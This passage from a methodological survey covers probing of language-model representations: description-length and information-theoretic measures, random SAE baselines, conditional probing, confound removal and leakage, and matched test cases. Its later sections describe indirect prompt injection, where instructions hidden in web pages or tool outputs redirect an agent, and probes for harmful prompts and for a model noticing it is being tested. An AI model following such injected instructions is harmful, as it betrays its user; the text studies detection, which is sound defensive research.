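Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the effort needed to predict the labels with a probe. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits at 0.99. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes 5.5 bits.

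Bob doesn't have the probe, however, so the total must cover the cost of giving him one. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price. She and Bob each train an identical probe on those labels, and she uses it to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time. With $K$ possible labels, $B$ batches ending at records $n_1 < \dots < n_B$, and $q_b$ for the probe trained on the first $n_b$ records, the description length is

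$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} \; \sum_{j=n_b+1}^{n_{b+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}.$$

A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well makes the early batches expensive. The alternative, a variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha).$$

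Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution Alice learns. The second term grows as the weights have to be more precise or further from $\alpha$. The two codes gave similar results, and the online code needs no change to an ordinary probe.

Voita and Titov found that description length distinguished real part-of-speech tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy the vectors encode random tags better than real ones. Description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across the ten probe settings they tried on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight,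 while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

Selectivity and description length disagree about which ELMo layer is better. Encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits with the first layer and 115 with the second, so description length favours the first. Selectivity favours the second because it rises when random tags are harder to learn, and those took 515 kilobits with the first layer and 717 with the second. The description length of the real tags is the better measure of where parts of speech are easiest to learn.

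Untrained networks also do well by this measure. For labelling grammatical relations, the online code took 175 kilobits with context-free word vectors, 106 with random layers on top of them, and 74 with ELMo's trained first layer. So random mixing of context accounted for 69 of the 101 kilobits that ELMo saved.

A short code means that the labels were easy to learn from the representation, but they may be easy to learn because a confound, such as sentence length or punctuation, predicts them. Description length therefore complements the baselines in the previous section but cannot replace them. Researchers still use it, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Pareto Probing* (2020) accounts for effort in another way, by comparing the best accuracy that representations allow at each level of probe complexity.

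### The dispute over probe size

A powerful probe can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves its input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares such a representation to a camera. A researcher can train a large network to recognise objects in a camera's images, but this does not show that the camera has learned to recognise objects. Simple probes are meant to avoid this problem, because they succeed only if the network being probed has already done most of the computation the task requires.

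Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. If probing asks how much information a representation $R$ carries about a property $T$, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information, and any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss in bits per label. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the label. A worse probe can only make this estimate too low, because it leaves more uncertainty. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it, and researchers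 should use the best probe they can train.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous, as when "love" is a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word a single label. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity chooses probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language.

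They accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that no probe is needed to find out how much information about grammar BERT's vectors carry. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different set of vectors, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. The vectors must then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The open question is how easily a probe can extract that information, and they call on the field to define ease of extraction properly.

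Their experiments support the same conclusion. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word embeddings, in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate of how much information the vectors carry. BERT's estimates were higher for parts of speech in only five languages. For grammatical relations they were higher in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT's estimate for parts of speech was 0.13 bits below fastText's. The true amount can't be lower for BERT, because its vector for a word also determines which word it is, and so determines the fastText vector. Even the best of the 50 probes had therefore missed some of the information in BERT's vectors. With limited data, using a bigger probe still leaves the question of how easily the information can be extracted.

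The two camps may be closer in practice than they seem. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend the distinction between learning a task and decoding a representation. But they also show that choosing probes by selectivity is equivalent, apart from irrelevant terms, to choosing them by information gained over a control. The two criteria agreed closely in their experiments.

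Kunz and Kuhlmann reject the conclusions people draw from either kind of probe. They trained a small probe to predict a word's neighbours, from a vocabulary of 8,282 words, using only that word's BERT vector. At the best layers, it predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Its accuracy was at most 12% at the layer before any context enters. A probe that receives one vector therefore effectively has access to a few words of the sentence, and could derive the grammar from those. They call this the context-only hypothesis, and argue that anyone claiming to have found linguistic structure should first rule it out.

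None of the usual controls rules out that the probe has learned the task from information about neighbouring words. Random labels and context-free vectors contain no such information. An untrained network contains some, but a trained one may store it in a form that is easier to use, without representing any grammar. Limiting the probe doesn't help either, because there is no theory of how small a probe must be before it cannot learn the task. If the probe could read grammar directly from BERT's middle layers, tight limits should favour those layers over the context-free layer. But when Kunz and Kuhlmann limited the training data to at most 1,024 examples of grammatical relations, the context-free layer did better.

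This is a strong objection to the claim that a network has built something like a parse tree. It has less force against a more modest claim, which Kunz and Kuhlmann accept, that a property is easier to learn from the representation than from a stated baseline. Researchers making that claim should compare the probe and the baseline at several probe sizes and amounts of data, since which one performs better can change. If a safety monitor stays accurate on new traffic, its developers have no reason to care whether the network or the probe learned the task.

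### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same problem, since a feature that seems to match a concept may depend little on what the SAE learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and added up about 20 of them to make each data point. Each SAE could learn exactly 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time.

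An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which strictly fixes the number of active features, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance.

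Real activations come without an answer key, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with handicapped ones. In one handicapped version, the directions that features write to stayed at their random starting values. In another, the weights that decide when a feature becomes active stayed random. The third let the output directions move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the best handicapped version came close to full training on every test:

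| Test | Fully trained | Best handicapped version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of AI-written feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature classification and 20 of 30 on editing facts. Which baseline does best also differs from test to test. Most of the near-ties come from the third version, which isn't very random because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that leaves plenty of room to learn. When the output directions were completely fixed, the score for editing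 facts fell to 0.55 and the variance explained fell to 0.57.

The criticism holds up best for single-feature classification, because the 0.69 in the table came from those completely fixed directions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. When a researcher picks the one that best separates a concept's examples from the SAE's 73,728 features, it will do fairly well by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related failure when the network underneath the SAE is random. A single feature's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has discovered a concept, unless it clearly exceeds the accuracy of the best feature in an SAE with random directions.

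## Measuring what the representation adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can give a badly wrong estimate of what a representation adds. Suppose one layer of a language model encoded part of speech only for words used in an uncommon way, such as "run" as a noun. Most words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe on this layer would score far below a baseline that uses only the word. The measured gain would be negative, even though the layer holds the information the baseline lacks.

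In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a case like this and propose a different subtraction. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together. The difference between the two scores, the conditional gain, measures what the representation adds to the baseline.

Negative gains can also mislead in practice. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared published probes of the board state with a baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored all flips. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty scored 74%, and the baseline scored 80%. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe scored 99% and the baseline 81%. The activations clearly held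 information about flips, but testing only the black and white labels would have missed it.

### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues had called for a proper definition of how easily a probe can extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They define information relative to a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ after seeing a representation $R$ is

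$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big],$$

where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label. In words, it is the average loss, in bits, of the best probe in the family. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$.

Processing can increase usable information only when the family is restricted. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, which processing cannot increase. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text does, but a linear probe can use very little of it. A network that decrypted the document would create usable information, and BERT may similarly create usable information about the grammar of a sentence.

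Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to a representation $R$ and a baseline $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R).$$

To estimate what the representation adds to the baseline, a researcher chooses a type of probe and trains two copies on the same records. One copy receives the baseline's features followed by zeros, and the other receives the baseline's features followed by the representation. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length and can be left out. The estimate is the difference between the two probes' average losses on the same test records.

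In principle, the conditional gain is never negative, because a probe can always give the representation zero weight. An estimate of it can be negative if the probe overfits, as probably happened in Tayebi Arasteh's study. A negative estimate is therefore a reason to check the fit. It does not mean that the representation removed information from the baseline.

The choice of probe family also affects what counts as an addition. Suppose a label depends only on whether a text is medium-length. A linear probe given length as a single number cannot separate medium-length texts from both short and long ones. If the network has an activation that is high for medium-length texts, the conditional gain will be large, even though length alone determines the label. Researchers can guard against this by giving the baseline length in bands, or by making both probes nonlinear, and checking whether the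 gain remains.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open, whether ELMo's first layer beats its second on parts of speech only because it makes words easier to identify. With ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline, the gains in bits were:

| Property | Separate scores, layer 1 | Separate scores, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
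|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The first layer is still ahead on parts of speech, but conditioning on the word vectors halves its lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. These are small differences, and the sentiment row shows that the estimates contain some error. A probe that has both inputs can always ignore the baseline, so the true conditional gain cannot be smaller than the difference between separate scores, yet for the first layer it came out at 0.17 against 0.18. (Sentiment has one label per sentence instead of one per word, so its estimates are probably the noisiest.)

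In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its input, information about parts of speech seems to fade in the later layers when judged by separate scores. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available from the input vectors fades, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. Conditioning narrowed the differences between layers for grammatical relations but left the pattern unchanged for named entities and sentiment, so separate scores are not always misleading.

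### Two predictors that are each right 80% of the time

The conditional gain needs a sensitive metric. For example, suppose half of all records are positive, and the baseline and the representation each give a yes-or-no answer that matches the label 80% of the time. Subtracting their scores gives a gain of zero, regardless of how their answers are related.

Before seeing either answer, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. With the baseline's answer it is

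$$H(Y \mid B) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

If the representation merely copies the baseline, its answer changes nothing, and the conditional gain is zero. Now suppose instead that their errors are independent. In 100 typical records, both are right on 64, both are wrong on 4, and they disagree on 32. When they agree, they are right 64 times in 68, or 94.1% of the time, which leaves 0.323 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, the label could equally well be either, which leaves 1 bit. The average is

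$$H(Y \mid B, R) = 0.68 \times 0.323 + 0.32 \times 1 = 0.540 \text{ bits},$$

so the conditional gain is 0.182 bits.

Accuracy does not measure this improvement. The best possible rule for combining the two predictors is right on the 64 records where both are right and on half of the 32 where they disagree. That makes 80 in 100, the same as the baseline alone. But combining them helps identify which answers to trust. A monitor that raised an alarm only when both predictors called a prompt harmful would be right about 94% of its alarms instead of 80%, although it would catch 64% of harmful prompts instead of 80%. AUC also rises, from 0.80 to 0.896. A researcher who reports only accuracy could therefore conclude that a representation adds nothing, even though it would make a monitor's alarms much more reliable.

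### Unique variance and separate penalties

For a numerical target, the corresponding measure is the unique variance of the representation:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{baseline and representation}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}.$$

The 80% example also works here if the label is coded as 0 or 1. The baseline and the representation each have an R² of 0.36 on their own. If their errors are independent, the two together have an R² of 0.53. So 0.17 is unique to each, and they share the remaining 0.19.

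Neuroscientists often use this method to work out which features of a film or story predict activity in a brain area. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, point out that a full breakdown into unique and shared parts needs a separate model for every combination of feature sets. One baseline and one representation need only three models, which is manageable, but the 22 feature sets in one of their examples would need more than four million.

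*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reconstructs a model's activations from features such as grammatical category and word identity, the reverse of ordinary probing. It leaves out one feature at a time to measure how much each contributes to the activations, which puts the features on a common scale. Ordinary probes cannot do this, because a probe may decode a speaker's identity accurately even when that identity accounts for little of the activations.

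Fitting the joint model needs some care. Ridge regression normally applies one penalty to all weights, but a baseline might have three features and the representation 4,096. A penalty strong enough to stop 4,096 weights from fitting noise will usually also shrink the three baseline weights too far. The joint model then makes poorer use of the baseline than the baseline model does, and the gain comes out too small or even negative. A weaker penalty would spare the baseline but let the representation overfit. Banded ridge regression avoids this choice by giving each set of features its own penalty:

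$$\min_{b_B,\, b_R} \; \lVert y - X_B b_B - X_R b_R \rVert^2 + \lambda_B \lVert b_B \rVert^2 + \lambda_R \lVert b_R \rVert^2.$$

The researcher chooses $\lambda_B$ and $\lambda_R$ together by cross-validation within the training data. Standard software is enough, because dividing every activation by 100 has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda_R$ by 10,000. If the representation is useless, cross-validation can yield a very large $\lambda_R$, which makes the joint model almost identical to the baseline model.

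Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an earlier study of films in which semantic features, describing objects and actions, were correlated with motion features. The semantic features predicted activity in low-level visual areas, which would suggest that those areas represent meaning. But when the researchers put both sets into one model with separate penalties, the model did not use the semantic features in low-level areas or the motion features in areas known for processing meaning.

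According to *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading*, most earlier models that combined feature sets used one penalty for all of them rather than a separate penalty for each. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) fits a model to each subset of features and tunes the penalty anew each time. This solves only part of the problem, because each joint model tuned this way still applies the same penalty to small and large feature sets.

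### How much room the baseline leaves

A conditional gain also depends on how much the baseline leaves to predict. Garg trained small transformers on simulated meta-analyses, where a network is given the results of several studies and estimates the effect they all measure. The best estimate depends on the studies' combined precision, which depends on each study's sampling variance and on how much the true effects differ between studies. The network is given the sampling variances but has to infer from the results how much the effects differ. Garg probed for the combined precision and used the sampling variances as the baseline.

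When Garg switched to data in which sampling noise dominated, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 in R². It would be natural to conclude that the representation had got worse. But the new data also revealed less about the differences between studies. Even a predictor that used the network's full input could now improve on the baseline by only 0.33, compared with 0.62 before. Garg calls this maximum the headroom, and divides the gain by it:

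$$\frac{R^2_{\text{baseline and representation}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{full input}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The result was 0.95 on both kinds of data, so the representation was capturing nearly all of what the data offered in each case.

This correction is harder to apply to real text, because nobody knows how well an ideal predictor could do. For published probes of language models, Garg assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which understates the representation's share if some labels are wrong or ambiguous. In other settings, a researcher can estimate the ideal predictor's performance by training a strong model on the full input, but if that model predicts poorly, the estimate will be too low and the representation's share too high.

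Even a rough ceiling helps to identify datasets that can't be used to test whether a representation adds to the baseline. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Counting short word sequences in the same conversations predicted these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attributes, so the activations could add almost nothing. These results don't show whether the probes would do better than word counts on ordinary conversations.

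### When the baseline is a noisy measurement

A representation can produce a positive conditional gain without containing a new kind of information, if it provides a second measurement of something the baseline measures badly. Suppose the label in the 80% example depends only on whether a text mentions an illness. The baseline, which uses a short list of keywords, and the representation each detect this correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The conditional gain is still 0.182 bits, even though both detect only vocabulary. If the baseline used a complete list of keywords, the gain would be zero.

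Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily a variable can seem to add predictive value when the control is measured imperfectly. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove up both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. They then controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, where only 40% of the variance reflected the temperature. A correlation of 0.33 remained and was highly significant. In 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales wrongly appeared to predict deaths "over and above" heat 92% of the time.

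Collecting more data makes this error more likely, because the leftover correlation is real and a larger sample makes it easier to detect. With 30,000 observations and weak correlations of 0.2, the false-positive rate was 25% when measurements were 80% reliable and 76% when they were 40% reliable, instead of the intended 5%. Probing studies often have thousands of records, so a tiny p-value for a conditional gain does not rule out this error.

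Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly but need either assumptions about its size or several measurements of the same thing. In probing, researchers can often reduce the error by measuring better. A program can count a text's words without error. Topic, formality and familiarity are harder to measure, so a researcher can build several baselines of increasing quality and check whether the representation's gain over them shrinks towards zero.

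Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, show how much a measured gain can depend on the baseline's quality. They predicted the recorded brain activity of two people who each looked at 10,000 photographs, and measured how much features from a vision model improved predictions made from an embedding of each photograph's written description. In brain areas that respond to places, the vision features added slightly more to a short caption than to a long narrative, by 0.012 in normalised correlation for one person and 0.015 for the other. When the researchers joined four captions to match the narrative's length, the result reversed, and the vision features added 0.031 and 0.023 less to the captions than to the narrative.

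Neither the vision features nor the brain data had changed, and the models had separate penalties for vision and language. Most of the reversal came from how well the text alone predicted brain activity. Longer text may give a less noisy measurement of what is in the photograph, or it may mention more of what is there. Averaging the embeddings of several ten-word samples from a narrative closed about three quarters of the gap between one sample and the whole narrative, which fits both explanations. The results come from only two people, so the exact figures may not generalise, but the reversal is a good reason to try more than one version of a baseline before interpreting a gain.

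### Removing the confound first

Instead of adding the baseline to the probe, a researcher can try to remove the confound from the representation and probe what remains. In confound regression, a linear model predicts each activation $x_j$ from the confounds $C$, and the probe receives only the residual:

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j - C\hat{\beta}_j.$$

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that regressing a confound out of the whole dataset at once can push performance below chance. They predicted gender from brain scans of 217 people and wanted to exclude the effect of brain size, since men's brains are larger on average. Brain size alone predicted gender with F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.81, depending on the tissue used to estimate it (chance was 0.5 and a perfect score is 1). After they regressed brain size out of the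 whole dataset, many of the classifiers did significantly worse than chance. In simulated data with no signal, accuracy fell as low as 0%.

Regressing out a confound on the whole dataset can make a probe wrong every time. Suppose the confound coincides exactly with the class, and each class has ten records. The regression makes the residuals of each class average zero. If a test record from class A has a residual of +0.9, the other nine in class A must sum to −0.9 and so average −0.1, while class B still averages zero. A probe trained on the remaining records learns that lower values indicate class A, so it assigns the test record to class B. A test record at −0.9 is misclassified for the same reason, with the signs reversed.

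The solution is to estimate $\hat{\beta}_j$ from the training records in each fold and apply it to both the training and the test records. When Snoek and colleagues did this, accuracy on the simulated data returned to chance. Accuracy in predicting gender from the brain scans was lower than before the removal but still significantly better than chance. In the version published in 2019, they conclude that only this method, of those tested, appeared to control for confounds properly.

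Even when fitted correctly, confound regression can remove real signal. Suppose an activation is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, plus some noise, and doesn't depend on length, but 80% of long prompts in the dataset are harmful and 80% of short ones are harmless. Regressing out length subtracts 0.6 from the activation for long prompts and adds 0.6 for short ones. For the 80% of prompts whose length fits the pattern, the two classes move from +1 and −1 to +0.4 and −0.4, so noise can easily make one look like the other. Snoek and colleagues use "true signal" for the variance that is related to the target but not to the confound. In this example, the variance that regression removes also comes from harmfulness.

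A conditional gain does not recover this signal, because everything the two share is also attributed to the baseline. For linear regression with no penalty and plenty of data, the R² from the residuals equals the unique variance. But the conditional method keeps the shared part visible in the scores of the separate models, while a researcher who sees only the residuals cannot tell how much shared signal was removed.

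Removal can also leave some of the confound behind. For a categorical confound such as language, researchers often find the directions that distinguish the categories and project them out of the activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports doing this for the language of mathematics problems. On three of four models, removing ten directions cut the accuracy of an existing language classifier to between 24.3% and 35.7%, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations could still identify the language. *Refit the Probe* (2026) advises retraining the probe after any removal, which requires only one more fit. Researchers have also tried removing dataset identity and, in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), the static-embedding structure in Llama-2's activations, and the same check applies to both.

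Removing a confound can also put information about it into the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, tested the most extreme case, in which the confound is the label itself. Removing it should make prediction impossible, but on data about bank customers, a small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When the researchers first shuffled every feature, so that the features contained no information about the label, the AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The mistake that Snoek and colleagues had identified does not explain these results, because the researchers fitted the regression that removes the confound on the training data only.

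The explanation is easiest to see with a feature that is always 0 or 1. Suppose it averages 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other. When the confound is binary, regressing it out subtracts each group's average, so zeros become −0.50 or −0.51 and ones become 0.50 or 0.49. These tiny differences identify the group perfectly. A decision tree can separate the groups with three thresholds, but a linear probe can't because it has only one. Skewed features can leak in a similar way when subtracting a group's average shifts its values into a gap in the other group's distribution.

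Real confounds can cause the same problem. Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.71, which rose to 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and a depression score. Removing the depression score alone gave an AUC of 0.84 even when the speech features were shuffled. The forest was probably detecting depression, which was common among the people with ADHD, but the higher AUC could easily be mistaken for a cleaner signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a milder case, in which removing age, sex and education slightly improved predictions from speech, and attributes the improvement to leakage.

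Linear probes seem to be safe from this form of leakage. In a test on ten benchmark datasets with the label as the confound, confound removal improved random forests on seven and decision trees on eight. Linear models got worse, as they should. Sparse autoencoder features look especially risky for nonlinear probes because most of their values are exactly zero. Subtracting a different average from each group would turn its zeros into a distinct value that reveals every record's group.

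When removing a confound improves a probe's score, Hamdan and colleagues recommend shuffling the features, repeating the removal and checking whether the probe still beats chance. If it does, that is strong evidence of leakage, but a score at chance does not rule leakage out. In one of their simulations, removal raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42 even though the feature was related to the target only through the confound. The leak depended on how the feature was distributed within each group. Shuffling across groups destroyed that pattern and did not detect the leak, but shuffling within each group did.

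## Building matched cases that simple statistics cannot separate

Confound regression works on existing data, and it can remove real signal or leak the confound back in. Matching changes the data instead. For each positive case, the researcher writes or finds a matched negative, which has the same length, position and format and differs only in the property of interest.

Let $c(x)$ be the simple statistics of case $x$. If every positive $x_i^{+}$ has a negative $x_i^{-}$ with

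$$c(x_i^{+}) = c(x_i^{-}),$$

then the statistics have the same distribution in both classes, and any baseline that uses only $c$ has an AUC of exactly 0.5, however flexible it is. A probe that does better on the same cases must be using something else. The guarantee covers only the statistics that the researcher matched, and only if the match is exact, which it often isn't.

### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

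Linguists test grammar with minimal pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 pairs generated from templates. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Even so, the changed word and its neighbours were often enough to identify the correct sentence. A model based only on how often runs of up to five words occur gave the correct sentence a higher probability in 61.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On irregular verb forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle") it reached 79.5%, not far below the 84.1% of the language model GPT-2.

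Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A word-count classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was 80.0% accurate on other originals but 51.0% accurate on rewritten ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism, and the workers had not changed such words. Training on the originals and their rewrites together raised accuracy on rewritten reviews to 87.3%. Training on the same total number of reviews, all of them originals, gave only 54.3%, so the improvement came from the matching rather than the extra data.

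Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to testing. Experts made small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually changing the correct answer, and the models' performance fell by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues warn that these contrast sets can only show that a model has not learned a distinction, because a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

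The same test works on a trained probe. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. Their probes, trained on the original harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones, classified 63% to 92% of the rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased some of the rewrites, keeping them harmless, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases. The probes evidently relied on how people tend to phrase harmful requests. They also relied on vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

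Matched cases can also go into the training data. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat. Devbunova matched the two classes on length, but the probe still classified 94.5% of real users' requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format. When the training data included both formats in both classes, that share fell to 7.2%.

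That is a large improvement, but it may not mean that the new probe detects testing. Its informal "test" examples were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and an opening line doesn't obviously reveal that anyone is being tested. The probe may instead have learned to recognise the sources of the data, which were the same in training and evaluation.

### A banner and its gibberish copy

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or files from strangers that an AI agent reads, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined probes for detecting such attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks and, at one step of each, drew a banner with a short malicious instruction on the screenshot. They trained a linear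 probe on 48 of the tasks and tested it on 20 others, where it separated the 20 steps with a banner from about 200 without, at an AUC of 0.998.

Only the attacked steps had a coloured banner containing malicious text. To find out whether the probe had detected the banner, the presence of text or its malicious meaning, Li and colleagues drew three other banners on the same screenshots, in the same place, font and colour. One contained the attack's characters shuffled into gibberish, one contained a harmless instruction of about the same length, and one was blank. They scored all of them with the original probe.

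| Banner | AUC against steps with no banner | AUC of the attack against this banner (95% interval) | Tasks where the attack scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | | |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) | 11 of 20 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) | 18 of 20 |
| Blank | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) | 20 of 20 |

The probe detected gibberish as well as it detected attacks, and it could not reliably distinguish the two. Its 0.998 result is therefore not evidence that it detects malicious content. It scored blank banners much lower, so it was not just detecting a coloured box either.

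The comparison with harmless instructions allows a somewhat more favorable interpretation. The attack scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 tasks, although the AUC was only 0.718 because it also compares banners on different pages. But there were only five harmless instructions, so peculiarities of one or two could have produced this result.

Li and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks, and these are wide because there were only twenty test tasks. The interval for gibberish reaches 0.647, so the probe may have some modest ability to distinguish gibberish from attacks. The gibberish also kept the attack's punctuation and capital letters, which might themselves suggest an attack.

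These results show only what the probe detected, and the model may represent more. Every banner in the training data was malicious, so a probe that detected any banner containing text would have fitted those data almost perfectly. Including harmless banners among the negative training examples might have produced a probe that separates them from malicious ones.

Li and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in text, either in the page's machine-readable description or in the output of a tool. The probes for these two attacks scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a logistic regression on four metadata numbers scored 1.000 on both. The four numbers were the step's position in the task, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. The last number is enough to separate attacked steps from clean ones, because it is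 zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one.

The difference can also be computed only from paired data, because a monitor in use never sees the clean version of an attacked page. No deployed baseline could therefore match the 1.000. That result shows that adding text made the two classes trivially separable, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on length. Li and colleagues recommend using only the other three numbers when the data are not paired.

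Another of their comparisons is stronger evidence against the text probes. When they put harmless text of about the same length into the same steps, the probes scored it higher than the malicious text in 70% of tasks for page descriptions and 85% for tool outputs.

### The same conversation without the attack

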